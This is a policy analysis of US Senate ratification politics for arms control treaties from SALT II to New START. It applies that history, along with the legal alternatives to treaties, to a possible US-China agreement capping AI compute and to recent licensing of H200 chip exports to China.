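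Platt's alternative was to emphasise, and sometimes deliberately overstate, what an agreement would do to prevent nuclear war. That would have been risky with this treaty, because Moynihan was already objecting that officials praised arms control agreements more than the warhead totals justified, and Jackson would readily have attacked an exaggeration. Platt's argument about timing is more convincing. The treaty Carter signed in 1979 was based largely on the agreement Gerald Ford had reached in 1974. If Carter had finished it in autumn 1977, when he said it was a few weeks away, the Senate could have voted before the Iranian revolution, the Cuban dispute and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

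Head counts suggest that SALT II was at risk of defeat before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Rowny, who resigned from the delegation over the treaty, later recalled that its supporters had about 55 votes and that it had been "dead in the water" for months before the invasion (the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, an oral history). He was an opponent recalling events long afterwards, but his number is close to Cranston's 50. Less partisan observers also thought the treaty was in trouble. Informal polls of uncommitted senators, including one by The New York Times, showed a serious possibility of defeat before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. In late October, one Senate source called the floor vote "too close to call".

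The counts are much weaker evidence that the Senate would have rejected the treaty. A senator could get concessions from Carter only while he stayed undecided, so Nunn and others had good reason to hold back their support until the last moment. Byrd warned in October that some senators would not declare themselves until they voted. A count of 55 may therefore have included all of the treaty's unconditional supporters but none of the senators who were still bargaining over their votes.

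The counts also don't show why senators opposed the treaty. Kupperman's explanation fits Jackson and the 20 or so senators who were firmly against the treaty from the start, since they objected to its terms. It fits Nunn less well, because he was asking for a larger defence budget and could have had one with the treaty unchanged. The nineteen senators who wrote to Carter were in between, since they welcomed his defence plans but had doubts about the terms.

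Public support for the treaty began falling before the worst of the shocks. In polls by NBC News and the Associated Press, it dropped from 72% in April 1979 to 50% in July and 43% in September. The first and largest drop came before the news about Cuba, so that news cannot explain it. The hearings and the campaign against the treaty may have mattered more, though many respondents knew very little about SALT.

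The treaty probably did not have 67 votes in December 1979. It might still have got them if Carter had satisfied Nunn and most of the other eighteen letter writers, and if nothing had gone wrong abroad. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended that chance and led Carter to ask for a delay in January, but he had still been many votes short after the summer and autumn hearings. If the treaty had had wide support in the autumn, the Senate could have approved it before the invasion.

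### Keeping the limits anyway

Carter met Ronald Reagan at the White House on 20 November 1980 and listed the advantages of honouring SALT II while it awaited ratification, according to the Office of the Historian. Reagan had criticised the treaty throughout the campaign. But as president he continued Carter's policy of complying as long as the Soviet Union did, and Leonid Brezhnev made a similar promise (Atomic Archive). The two countries largely kept to the terms until 1986, a year after the treaty was due to expire (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022)).

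This was possible because the limits required little of the United States. In June 1979 it was already below the first ceiling and only 33 launchers or bombers above the later one. The weapons belonged to the government, so the president could stay within the limits without the consent of 67 senators by deciding which weapons to keep in service.

Without ratification, though, no treaty in force obliged Moscow to remove the 254 launchers and bombers it had above the lower ceiling, and each side could stop complying whenever it chose. After Reagan gave up the limits, the Senate tried to restore the most important ones through ordinary legislation. In October 1987 it voted 55 to 44 to keep alive a binding proposal by Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat, that would have forced Reagan to observe them (Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes for Compliance With SALT II* (1987)). Approving a treaty would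 have taken 11 more votes.

An informal freeze on compute would be harder for a president to maintain than the SALT II limits were. Reagan could retire an old submarine to make room for a new one, but most American AI chips belong to companies that would want to buy more. A Chinese government that had seen one president drop an unratified agreement might also doubt that the next would keep his word.

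## What has decided later Senate votes on arms control?

Since SALT II, the president's party has predicted Senate votes on nuclear arms treaties better than the treaties' terms have. The Senate approved the treaties signed by Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush almost unanimously. It rejected one signed by Bill Clinton, and it approved one signed by Barack Obama only after he promised a large sum for nuclear weapons.

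| Treaty and year of vote | President | Vote | Republicans in favour | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Reagan (Republican) | 93 to 5 | 42 of 46 | The Soviet Union destroys 1,752 missiles and the United States 867 |
| START I, 1992 | Bush (Republican) | 93 to 6 | 38 of 43 | Both sides cut long-range nuclear weapons by about 40% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | Clinton (Democrat) | 48 to 51 | 4 of 55 | No country tests nuclear weapons |
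| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71 to 26 | 13 of 42 | Each side keeps at most 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers |

### Two easy approvals

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 300 and 3,400 miles. The Soviet Union had more of them, so it had to destroy about twice as many as the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies INF; Dole and Byrd to Fly to Moscow*. Equal compute caps would instead require the United States to give up more than China.

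Reagan still had to give senators something in return for their votes, though not weapons. His administration had tried to reinterpret the 1972 treaty on missile defences so that it could test new ones. Democrats, who controlled the Senate, attached a condition to the INF Treaty that barred any president from changing the Senate's understanding of it without the Senate's approval. Twenty Republicans supported the condition, and Reagan said he doubted that it was constitutional, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Secretary of State George Shultz also had to return to Geneva to settle questions from two committees with the Soviets. Senators reviewing a compute treaty could likewise send negotiators back over an unclear definition of a chip.

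START I passed the Senate even more easily. Bush signed it in July 1991, and by the time of the vote the Soviet Union no longer existed. *Statement on Senate Ratification of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Bush, 1992) lists Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the other parties. The treaty came with protocols on throw-weight and missile test data, two subjects that senators had fought over in 1979. A few conservatives tried to block it, but the Senate voted 87 to 6 to end their filibuster and 83 to 16 against an amendment to delay the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Clears Way to START Approval*). Only five Republicans and one Democrat voted against the treaty (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress*, 1992).

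### The test ban

Clinton's treaty did not require the United States to dismantle anything. He argued that its main effect would be to stop other countries from testing. The then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several former chairmen joined him at a White House event a week before the vote, according to the Arms Control Association.

Leading senators of both parties tried to postpone the 1999 vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, probably until 2001. Even some opponents of the treaty, such as the Virginia Republican John Warner, wanted a delay, but talks to arrange one collapsed on the day of the vote. The treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed, with only four Republicans in favour (USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999)).

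The Senate has not reversed that defeat. In 2024 Mallory Stewart, the Biden administration's assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that the administration supported the treaty but that she expected "the same stalemate" if it simply pressed the Senate again (Kimball and Giacomo (2024), in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*). A president with a compute treaty would therefore have good reason to avoid a vote he might lose.

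### Two similar treaties, two different votes

The terms of a treaty explain only part of this record. In 2002 George W. Bush signed a short treaty with Russia, known as SORT, that limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads. Democrats complained that it had no inspection system of its own and relied on the one in START I. The Senate still approved it 95 to 0 (the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003)).

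New START replaced SORT with a limit of 1,550 warheads and new inspections. The limit was lower, but the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so by some counts the cut was smaller than SORT's. According to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*, American military leaders, allied governments and nearly every former Republican secretary of state endorsed the treaty. Yet 26 Republicans voted against it, including Mitch McConnell, the party's leader in the Senate, who had voted for START I (Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote* (2010)).

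Relations with Moscow had also changed. They were good in 2002, but Russia invaded Georgia in 2008. The parties had grown further apart too. Some of the 26 would probably have supported the same treaty from a Republican president, but it is hard to say how many.

### Why a hawk's signature reassures senators

Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, which is supposed to have protected him from charges of weakness when he visited China in 1972. Political scientists have turned "only Nixon could go to China" into the hypothesis that hawkish leaders suffer less political damage than doves when they make peace with an enemy.

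*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains how a president's attitude to arms control could affect Senate votes on it. The president knows more than most senators about whether the other country will keep its word. If he would refuse a deal he thought unsafe, senators can infer from his signature that he trusts this one. They can infer much less if he wants to cut weapons anyway.

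In the model, each politician's payoff is (1 − m) + g × m/(m + r). Here m is the share of American resources that goes to the military, r is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician cares about the contest with the rival, which is higher for hawks. The first term is what remains for civilian use, and the second is what the country wins from the contest, weighted by g.

Suppose that the United States and its rival each spend 20% of their resources on their militaries, and a treaty would cut both to 10%. If the rival complies, the United States still wins half of the prize they are competing for and saves 10% of its resources, so everyone gains. If the rival cheats and stays at 20%, the American share of the prize drops from a half to a third. The United States then saves 0.1 but loses g/6, where g is the value a person places on the whole prize, so the treaty is still worthwhile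 to anyone whose g is below 0.6. A president with a g of 0.4 would therefore sign even if he expected cheating, but one with a g of 1 would sign only if he expected the rival to comply, so senators could treat his signature as evidence that he did.

In 2010 Republicans made almost the same argument. Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama said that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons could not be an effective negotiator. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy for Obama, recalled that Bush could have told senators to trust him but Obama could not.

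In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) looked for the same advantage in public opinion. They ran survey experiments, which randomly vary one detail of a story, such as a leader's reputation, and compare people's reactions. They found that hawks were better placed at home than doves to begin reconciling with an enemy.

Mattes and Weeks later argued in *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (2022) that hawks may be at a disadvantage abroad, which could cancel out their advantage at home. The other country also has to respond well, and it may doubt a hawk's good intentions. A president tough enough on China to win over the Senate might have more trouble persuading Xi Jinping.

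These experiments tested how the public reacts, not how senators vote, and a treaty can pass or fail with few voters paying attention. A Pew poll in December 2010 found majority support for New START, but 83% of respondents had heard little or nothing about it.

### What Obama paid

Kreps and colleagues think that doves can win Senate approval for arms control but have to give up more to get it. If Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, they write, "he could have gone to China, but his ticket would have been more expensive".

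The president pays an endorser, a senator who knows the subject and whom others trust to be tough. Most senators have no time to study missile limits, so they follow a colleague who has studied them. The endorser can ask for something in return, usually military spending that the treaty does not restrict. In the model, the endorsement is informative even when everyone knows that the president bought it, because an endorser who expected the rival to cheat would demand more. A moderate price is therefore a sign that the deal is safe.

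For New START, Republicans left the bargaining to Jon Kyl of Arizona, their deputy leader, who had opposed arms control treaties for years. Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican, said of Kyl, "When he talks, we listen." Officials contacted Kyl at least thirty times between August 2009 and November 2010. Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010 with a promise of $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons over ten years. After Republicans made large gains in the November elections, Obama added $4.1 billion, and the administration put the new total at $85 billion. He also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit American missile defences.

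Kyl turned Obama down anyway. On 16 November he said he did not think the Senate could finish with New START before the new Congress. A Senate staff member told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up". Obama pressed on without Kyl rather than wait for a Senate with more Republicans. He kept the money on offer and found another endorser in Bob Corker, a conservative from Tennessee.

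The Democrats and two independents supplied 58 votes for the treaty. Because three senators did not vote, it needed 65 votes instead of 67, so seven Republicans would have been enough. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298*.

Nixon had conceded less for the 1972 agreements. He had promised the Joint Chiefs new weapons, but Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" this anyway. Obama also accepted that the nuclear arsenal needed work. He described the $85 billion as more than he would have chosen to spend, and only that extra amount was a concession to win votes.

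### How far the theory reaches

Kreps and colleagues support their model with case studies of four agreements, all with Moscow. In each of the two pairs, a Republican president had an easier time than a Democratic one. They did not study the test ban in the same detail, although it is the one treaty in their list that the Senate voted down. If enough money or an influential endorser could have saved it, that would be good evidence for their theory. If nothing could have, then some treaties have no price that a Democratic president can pay. (Their table of treaties dates the START I vote to 1994 and puts Democratic support for New START at 90%. The roll calls show 1992, and every Democrat who voted in 2010 voted yes.)

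The New START case does not prove that the money won the votes either. Kyl got most of what he wanted and still voted no, and the Republicans who voted yes had also heard support for the treaty from generals and former Republican secretaries of state.

A president would probably have to concede more to win Senate votes for a compute treaty than in these cases. Kreps and colleagues say that few interest groups lobby on arms control, and that in fields where many do, such as trade, a president has to satisfy more people and has less of an information advantage. Nvidia, the cloud companies and the AI laboratories all have money at stake in chips and experts of their own. A compute cap would also limit something that nearly every new weapon depends on, whereas a nuclear treaty covers a few kinds of weapon and leaves the Pentagon free to spend on others. The president would therefore have less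 to offer senators, but could still promise ships, munitions and conventional missiles. Moscow does not seem to have objected when Carter and Obama offered new weapons to win votes, but Beijing might object to a naval build-up intended for a conflict over Taiwan.

The model also includes a senator's wish to deny the other party's president a victory. Mathematically, this partisanship has the same effect as being more hawkish. As polarisation grows, every Democratic president therefore has to offer more to win senators' votes, and the same could be true of a Republican who needs Democratic votes.

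### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Biden administration had already used the only extension that the treaty allowed.

Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's arms control envoy in 2020, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee before New START expired. In that testimony, *Arms Race 2.0*, he argued against informally keeping to the treaty's limits. He said that China had more than 600 operational warheads and would have at least 1,500 by 2035, about as many as the United States and Russia each had deployed. He thought any new agreement had to cover China as well as all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START left out. He opposed any militarily significant limits until the administration had worked out what forces it needed.

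Republicans who agree with Billingslea would probably ask for a study of how much compute the United States needs before a compute treaty, and that study could easily conclude that the country needs a large lead. But Billingslea also supported Trump's wish to avoid a three-way arms race and suggested smaller steps, such as having countries give notice of missile launches and promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring. An agreement to give notice of very large training runs would be closer to these steps than a cap on chips would.

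He also accused Russia of flagrantly violating New START. Stewart's account was more mixed. American intelligence believed that Russia was still within the numerical limits at the end of 2023, but Russia had suspended its participation, and without the treaty's inspections the United States could not be as confident about later years. Senators could face the same problem with China, because if it stopped admitting inspectors to its data centres, their last reliable count of its chips would soon be out of date.

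The Senate has never voted on a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and China alone. American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in November 2023, the first in several years. Stewart said that many American questions went unanswered. As of April 2024, China had not accepted an American proposal that each side announce its missile tests, although China already had such an arrangement with Russia.

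### Counting to 67

Democrats won at least 56 of the 100 Senate seats for the Congress that begins in January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If all 100 senators are present, a treaty needs 67 votes, so even with all 56 Democrats in favor it needs 11 of the 44 Republicans. It needs one more Republican for each Democrat who votes against it.

| Democrats voting no | Republicans needed | Share of the 44 Republicans |
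|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 25% |
| 3 | 14 | 32% |
| 6 | 17 | 39% |
| 10 | 21 | 48% |

Absences would lower the number of votes needed, as they did in 2010. If three Republicans stayed away, the treaty would need 65 votes, and 56 Democrats would need only nine Republicans to join them. A senator who does not want to vote for a treaty can therefore help it a little by missing the vote.

Past votes imply very different results for a Senate with this party split. If Republicans supported a compute treaty at the rate they supported New START, it would get 13 or 14 of their votes and could still pass if two or three Democrats voted no. At the test ban's rate, it would get about three Republican votes and fall eight votes short. START I is the closest match in numbers, because that Senate had 57 Democrats and 43 Republicans. The president was a Republican, and at the START I rate, 39 Republicans would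 vote yes.

START I is a poor guide to a compute treaty in other ways. It required a collapsed rival to disarm alongside the United States, whereas a parity treaty would help a rising rival catch up. It also had almost no Democratic opponents. Democrats willingly helped a Republican president limit nuclear weapons in 1988 and 1992. The next Senate's Democrats may be less willing to help Trump reach a deal on chips, since their leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised to investigate both the administration and Nvidia.

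Senators are also unlikely to see Trump as a hawk on this subject. In the theory, Nixon's signature reassured people because they believed he would not have made the concession without a good deal. Trump agreed to sell H200 chips to China without any arms control agreement. A senator could conclude that he would let the lead shrink whether or not China kept its promises, which would make him a dove in the model. Trump might then have to offer concessions to win an endorsement, as Obama did.

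### Which Republicans?

The most valuable Republican would be one with a record of confronting China who knows chips or defence well and could tell colleagues that the treaty was safe. Senators who lack the time or expertise to judge the treaty themselves would follow that senator's vote, as Alexander followed Kyl's lead in the bargaining. The senator would probably demand large concessions, and Obama's experience suggests having a second candidate ready.

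Moderates with less to fear from their party's voters would be easier to win over. MPR News' *Senate ratifies nuke pact, delivering win to Obama* (2010) notes that Scott Brown, who was facing re-election in heavily Democratic Massachusetts, voted for New START, while some of the treaty's fiercest critics were possible presidential candidates. Trump cannot run again in 2028, so Republican senators who hope to succeed him would have a similar reason to attack a treaty with China. Howard Baker was in much the same position when he came out against SALT II.

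A Republican president could also call on senators who vote with him out of loyalty. In 1972 Alexander Haig, then Kissinger's deputy, predicted trouble from the Republican right over Nixon's agreements but thought "they have nowhere else to go". Such loyalty could supply many of the 11 votes if Trump campaigned for the treaty himself. A Democratic president would get none of them that way and would depend on moderates and on the endorser, who would want something in return.

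## Could a president avoid the two-thirds vote?

A president who could not find 11 Republican senators to support a compute treaty could put the agreement in another legal form. Presidents now make executive agreements and non-binding arrangements more often than treaties, according to *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service. These forms need fewer votes or none, but a president could not use them to cap private data centres without Congress.

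| Form | Vote needed | Legal force | How a later president can leave | Arms control precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Binding, sometimes also as American law | Gives the notice that the treaty requires | New START, 2010 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in each chamber | Binding, with the force of an act of Congress | Gives notice, but related laws stay until Congress repeals them | Interim Agreement, 1972 |
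| Sole executive agreement | None | Binding between governments, less certain in American courts | Gives notice | Standstill with the Soviet Union, 1972 |
| Political commitment | None | Not legally binding | Stops complying | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

### How the four forms work

The treaty is the only form of international agreement that the Constitution describes. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains that some treaties are self-executing, meaning courts can apply them without further legislation, and that these have the same status as a federal statute.

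Congressional-executive agreements are common in trade but rare in arms control. The Office of Legal Counsel (1996), which advises the executive branch on the law, considers them firmly constitutional. Its opinion cites a 1990 study that found only three such agreements on political and military subjects since 1970. Two were about American monitors and peacekeepers in the Sinai, and the third was the Interim Agreement, the freeze on missile launchers that preceded SALT II. In the letter submitting the freeze, the secretary of state described it as a stopgap until the two sides had negotiated a fuller treaty, and recommended that both chambers approve it by joint resolution. A president could also describe a three-year compute freeze as a stopgap, but not permanent parity.

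An agreement in this form would need far fewer Republican votes. Opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so with all 56 Democrats in favour, the president would need four Republicans instead of 11. Congress could also agree in advance to a fast-track vote, as it often does for trade agreements, and the Democrats could then pass the agreement without any Republicans. But the president would also need the House, and either chamber could insist on conditions. Henry Jackson, for example, attached his demand for equal forces to the resolution that approved the Interim Agreement.

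Presidents have mostly used sole executive agreements for matters such as settling financial claims and arranging truces. The nearest precedent in arms control is an agreement Richard Nixon made with the Soviet leadership in May 1972, which lasted about four months. It committed each side, while their two new arms agreements awaited approval, to do nothing that those agreements prohibited.

Breaking a political commitment does not violate international law. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted international inspections and limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the United States and its partners lifted sanctions. Existing laws let Barack Obama waive the American sanctions, so he could carry out the American part of the deal without new legislation.

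Two months before the Iran deal, Congress passed a law giving itself time to review the text and vote to disapprove it. That September, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 they needed. If the resolution had passed, Obama could have vetoed it, and 34 senators would have been enough to uphold his veto. The deal survived with 42 senators on its side, while a treaty would have needed 67 votes.

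The deal is a good precedent for selling China chips in exchange for inspections, because the president already controls export licences. It did not limit any American weapon or industry, so it is a poor precedent for a compute cap.

### The arms control statute

A 1961 law restricts what a president can promise without a vote in Congress. Section 2573 of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* forbids action under any act of Congress that would "obligate the United States to reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner". The exceptions are for the treaty power and for limits that Congress authorises in a further law. The prohibition covered even minor limits until 1994, when Congress added the words about military significance.

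The law does not appear to cover political commitments, because they do not legally "obligate" the United States to do anything. Presidents have also limited weapons without any agreement. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush said he would withdraw most of the short-range nuclear weapons the United States kept abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps a week later. Neither promise was binding, and the Senate did not vote on Bush's.

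A president who wanted a binding agreement might argue that the law covers only what he does under an act of Congress, and that he was acting under the Constitution. *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972), an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, weakens that argument. The office told Nixon's White House that the law was meant to stop presidents from making arms limitation agreements on their own. It approved the standstill only because Nixon was seeking Congress's approval for both agreements, and it acknowledged that there could be a "technical argument" against even that.

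By the same reasoning, a president could sign a compute treaty and follow parts of it while the Senate considered it. The justification for doing so would weaken if he never sent the treaty to the Senate, and would probably disappear if the Senate rejected it.

The statute allows an act of Congress in place of a treaty, but the Senate has taken a stricter view. Its resolution approving New START declared that militarily significant arms reductions "may be made only pursuant to the treaty-making power", according to the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). This declaration could not change the statute, because the House never voted on it. But a senator who opposed a congressional-executive agreement on compute could quote it. Chuck Schumer, now the Democratic leader, voted for the resolution.

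### Are data-centre chips armaments?

If chips are not armaments, the 1961 law does not prevent a president from promising to limit civilian chips. Under the U.S. Code, arms control covers "armaments of all kinds", but the code's list of definitions does not include "armament".

In ordinary use, "armaments" means weapons and military equipment, and most AI chips are in commercial data centres serving private customers. The law seems to distinguish weapons from technology that might have military uses. A later section, on what agencies must tell the secretary of state, lists programmes for "armaments, ammunition, implements of war, or military facilities" separately from other programmes involving "technology with potential military application". Section 2573 also refers to the armaments "of the United States", which could mean weapons the government owns rather than chips that belong to Amazon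 or Google.

Opponents could reply that the separate item also includes "weapons systems", which are armaments, so Congress was not carefully separating weapons from everything else. American officials also defend the chip controls on military grounds, and a senator could fairly say that if a chip is a military asset in Beijing, it is also one in Virginia. The Pentagon uses commercial data centres too, so a national cap might directly limit the armed forces.

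The wording of the law favours the narrower meaning. A cap on civilian data centres would probably fall outside the law, while a binding limit on the Pentagon's own compute would probably fall within it. But a president would gain little from winning this argument, because the law is only a prohibition and escaping it would not give him power over private companies.

### The 2015 cyber agreement with China

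A similar question came up in September 2015, when American and Chinese negotiators were discussing a promise not to be the first to use cyberweapons to cripple the other country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. *Does President Obama Have to Send the “Cyber Arms Control” Agreement*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, concluded that such a promise might have to go to the Senate as a treaty, because the United States would be giving up the use of certain weapons. The post said that the Senate would probably refuse and that Obama would probably choose a sole executive agreement instead, though it was unclear whether the Constitution allowed one.

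In the comments, one reader said he had assumed the deal would be a political commitment. Another argued that the president, as commander-in-chief, could make a binding promise about the use of cyberweapons unless Congress had legislated against it. The author replied that this seemed to imply a president could also launch cyberattacks on his own authority.

Obama and Xi Jinping settled for a political commitment that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The Senate never voted on it, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

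The commander-in-chief argument would cover some AI agreements. A president can promise that humans will take part in the armed forces' decisions, as Trump did in the unwritten Shenzhen understanding, because he commands those forces. But a promise to cap American compute would mostly be about what private companies such as Microsoft will do, and he does not command them.

### What needs legislation

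A president can do a good deal alone. He can tell the Commerce Department to license chip exports, unless Congress has banned them, and he can issue a joint statement with Xi. He can also slow some of the government's own projects. In 1972 Defence Secretary Melvin Laird suspended construction of a missile defence site in Montana before the Senate had voted on the treaty limiting such sites. The Office of Legal Counsel saw no legal obstacle, because defence contracts let the government cancel work for its own convenience and the laws funding the site did not require it to spend the money. In 1974, however, Congress passed a law that made it harder for presidents to withhold funds.

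The government has no such contracts with most private data centres. To stop Amazon or Google from adding chips, it would almost certainly need a law that set the cap and punished companies for exceeding it. The leading Supreme Court case on presidential power arose in 1952, when Harry Truman seized the country's private steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Courts still use Justice Robert Jackson's framework from that case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). Under it, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when Congress has forbidden it.

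A president might claim the authority under existing emergency laws, but would probably be sued. Courts have often dismissed lawsuits over foreign policy because the plaintiffs, including members of Congress, could not show a specific injury to themselves. But a company that had to switch off billions of dollars' worth of chips could easily show such an injury.

Inspections would need legislation too. The U.S. Code lets the secretary of state plan for arms control inspections but carry them out only "as authorized by law". Congress would also have to provide the money. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers private chemical plants, in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that opened American plants to inspectors until October 1998.

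Congress could also take away the president's control over chip exports. It could pass a strict ban, or it could pass a review law such as the AI OVERWATCH Act and then vote to block a sale. A joint statement with Xi could not override either restriction. Unless the law let the president waive the restriction, he would need another act of Congress, or possibly a later self-executing treaty, to lift it.

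Under present law, a deal that traded American chips for inspections of Chinese data centres could go ahead without a vote in Congress, but one that capped American companies' compute would need legislation whatever its form. A congressional-executive agreement suits a cap because the same act could approve the agreement and impose the limit on companies. It would avoid the two-thirds vote but would still need a majority in the House and, in most cases, 60 votes in the Senate.

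### How Congress can obstruct an agreement

Members of Congress can make an agreement hard to carry out even if they never get to vote on it. In the 1990s Bill Clinton's administration negotiated changes to the 1972 treaty on missile defences, including one that would add former Soviet republics as parties. The Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run* lists three laws that Congress passed in response. One required amendments to go through the treaty process, and another restricted funding for an agreement on which defences the treaty covered. The third made Clinton report whether the changes altered the treaty's substance.

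Clinton's Office of Legal Counsel had "serious doubts" that a bill dictating the form of an agreement was constitutional, according to its *Constitutionality of Legislative Provision Regarding ABM Treaty* (1996). But in May 1997 senators approved changes to a separate treaty on conventional forces in Europe on condition that he submit the addition of new parties to the ABM Treaty for their consent. Clinton agreed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton to Submit ABM Amendments' to the Senate*.

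If a president made a compute agreement alone, Congress could pass a review law like the one for the Iran deal. If that law let the agreement take effect unless Congress disapproved, the president could veto the disapproval and would need only 34 senators to uphold the veto. If it required Congress to approve the agreement first, the president would need majorities in both chambers. Trump could veto the review law itself, but Congress could attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, which presidents rarely veto.

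Reporting duties make it harder to keep a deal secret. Since September 2023, disclosure rules for agencies have covered some non-binding arrangements as well as binding agreements. An unwritten understanding would give Congress no text to review, but the two governments could more easily disagree about what they had promised.

Congress can also require certifications that an honest official would struggle to sign. For New START, the president had to certify every year that the United States could monitor Russian compliance effectively. Epoch AI's highest estimate for chips smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest. An official who could not narrow that range would have trouble certifying that China was within a compute cap.

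### What could China count on?

Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Xi would have to consider whether any American promise would hold after that. The Iran nuclear deal, to which China was also a party, is a discouraging example. In March 2015 Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republicans warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Trump left the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within its limits. Iran began to exceed those limits in 2019.

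A treaty would be only somewhat safer. Ending treaties without asking Congress became normal for presidents during the twentieth century, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring 120 days' notice before the United States began to leave the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The Trump administration left without giving that notice, and the Office of Legal Counsel said that Congress had no power to require it. In 2023 Congress prohibited presidents from taking the United States out of NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. Congress could protect a compute treaty in the same way, but no court has decided whether such a law is constitutional.

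A statutory cap on American companies would be harder to drop, because it would stay in force until Congress repealed it. If a new president left the agreement and Congress did not act, American companies would still be capped even though Chinese companies no longer were. To prevent this, Congress would probably write the law so that the cap ended if either country left the agreement.

Promises can also last without legal protection if they require little sacrifice, as the SALT II limits did. Compute parity would require far more. China could take more than a decade to reach parity, so the promise might have to survive the presidential elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036.

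China would therefore have good reason to ask for chips early in any deal. If the next president abandoned the deal, China could keep using the chips it had received, but it would lose the benefit of any promised American restraint. The United States would worry that China might take the chips and then turn the inspectors away. The two governments could reduce both risks by trading in small steps, with each batch of chips following a round of inspections.

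## Has the Trump administration already accepted a smaller lead?

The Trump administration has accepted a smaller lead in principle. In December 2025 Donald Trump used the president's control over export licences, without needing any other authority, to offer China more computing power than Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. China has received few of the chips, if any, so the offer has barely changed the compute lead. It is still the best test so far of whether an administration can narrow the lead without Congress.

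The offer covers Nvidia's H200 and a similar AMD chip, the MI325X. Trump announced on 8 December that he would allow the sales in exchange for a 25% fee for the government, according to JD Supra (2026), a legal news service. The Commerce Department set the terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on 15 January. Until then the department had presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. It would now consider each application, provided the seller certified that the sale would not delay any American order and that no military user would have access to the chips. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, puts the new performance limit at 13 times the old one.

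The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the 25% fee as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they have to enter the United States on their way to China because the rule requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from every shipment on American soil. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes a diagram of the route.

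Between December 2025 and 11 May 2026, companies applied to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868. The public learned this only in November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records. Tencent could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000 and Baidu 43,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All three are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so Alibaba's chips alone would have provided nearly as much computing power as Huawei's data centre at Horinger. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) notes that the records list the approved orders as "not shipped".

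### How the cap works

Sales of each product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have bought since that product went on sale. The limit is measured in processing performance, but because it applies to each product separately, it has the same effect as a limit on the number of chips. The rule does not cap China's total compute.

CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s by the end of 2025, 85% of them (1.7 million) to American customers. The cap is half of that 1.7 million, or 850,000, plus about 40,000 H200-equivalents for AMD's chip, for a total of 890,000. CNAS does not expect the cap to rise much, because American buyers have moved on to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), projects that the cap will grow by about 150,000 a quarter at first and then level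 off.

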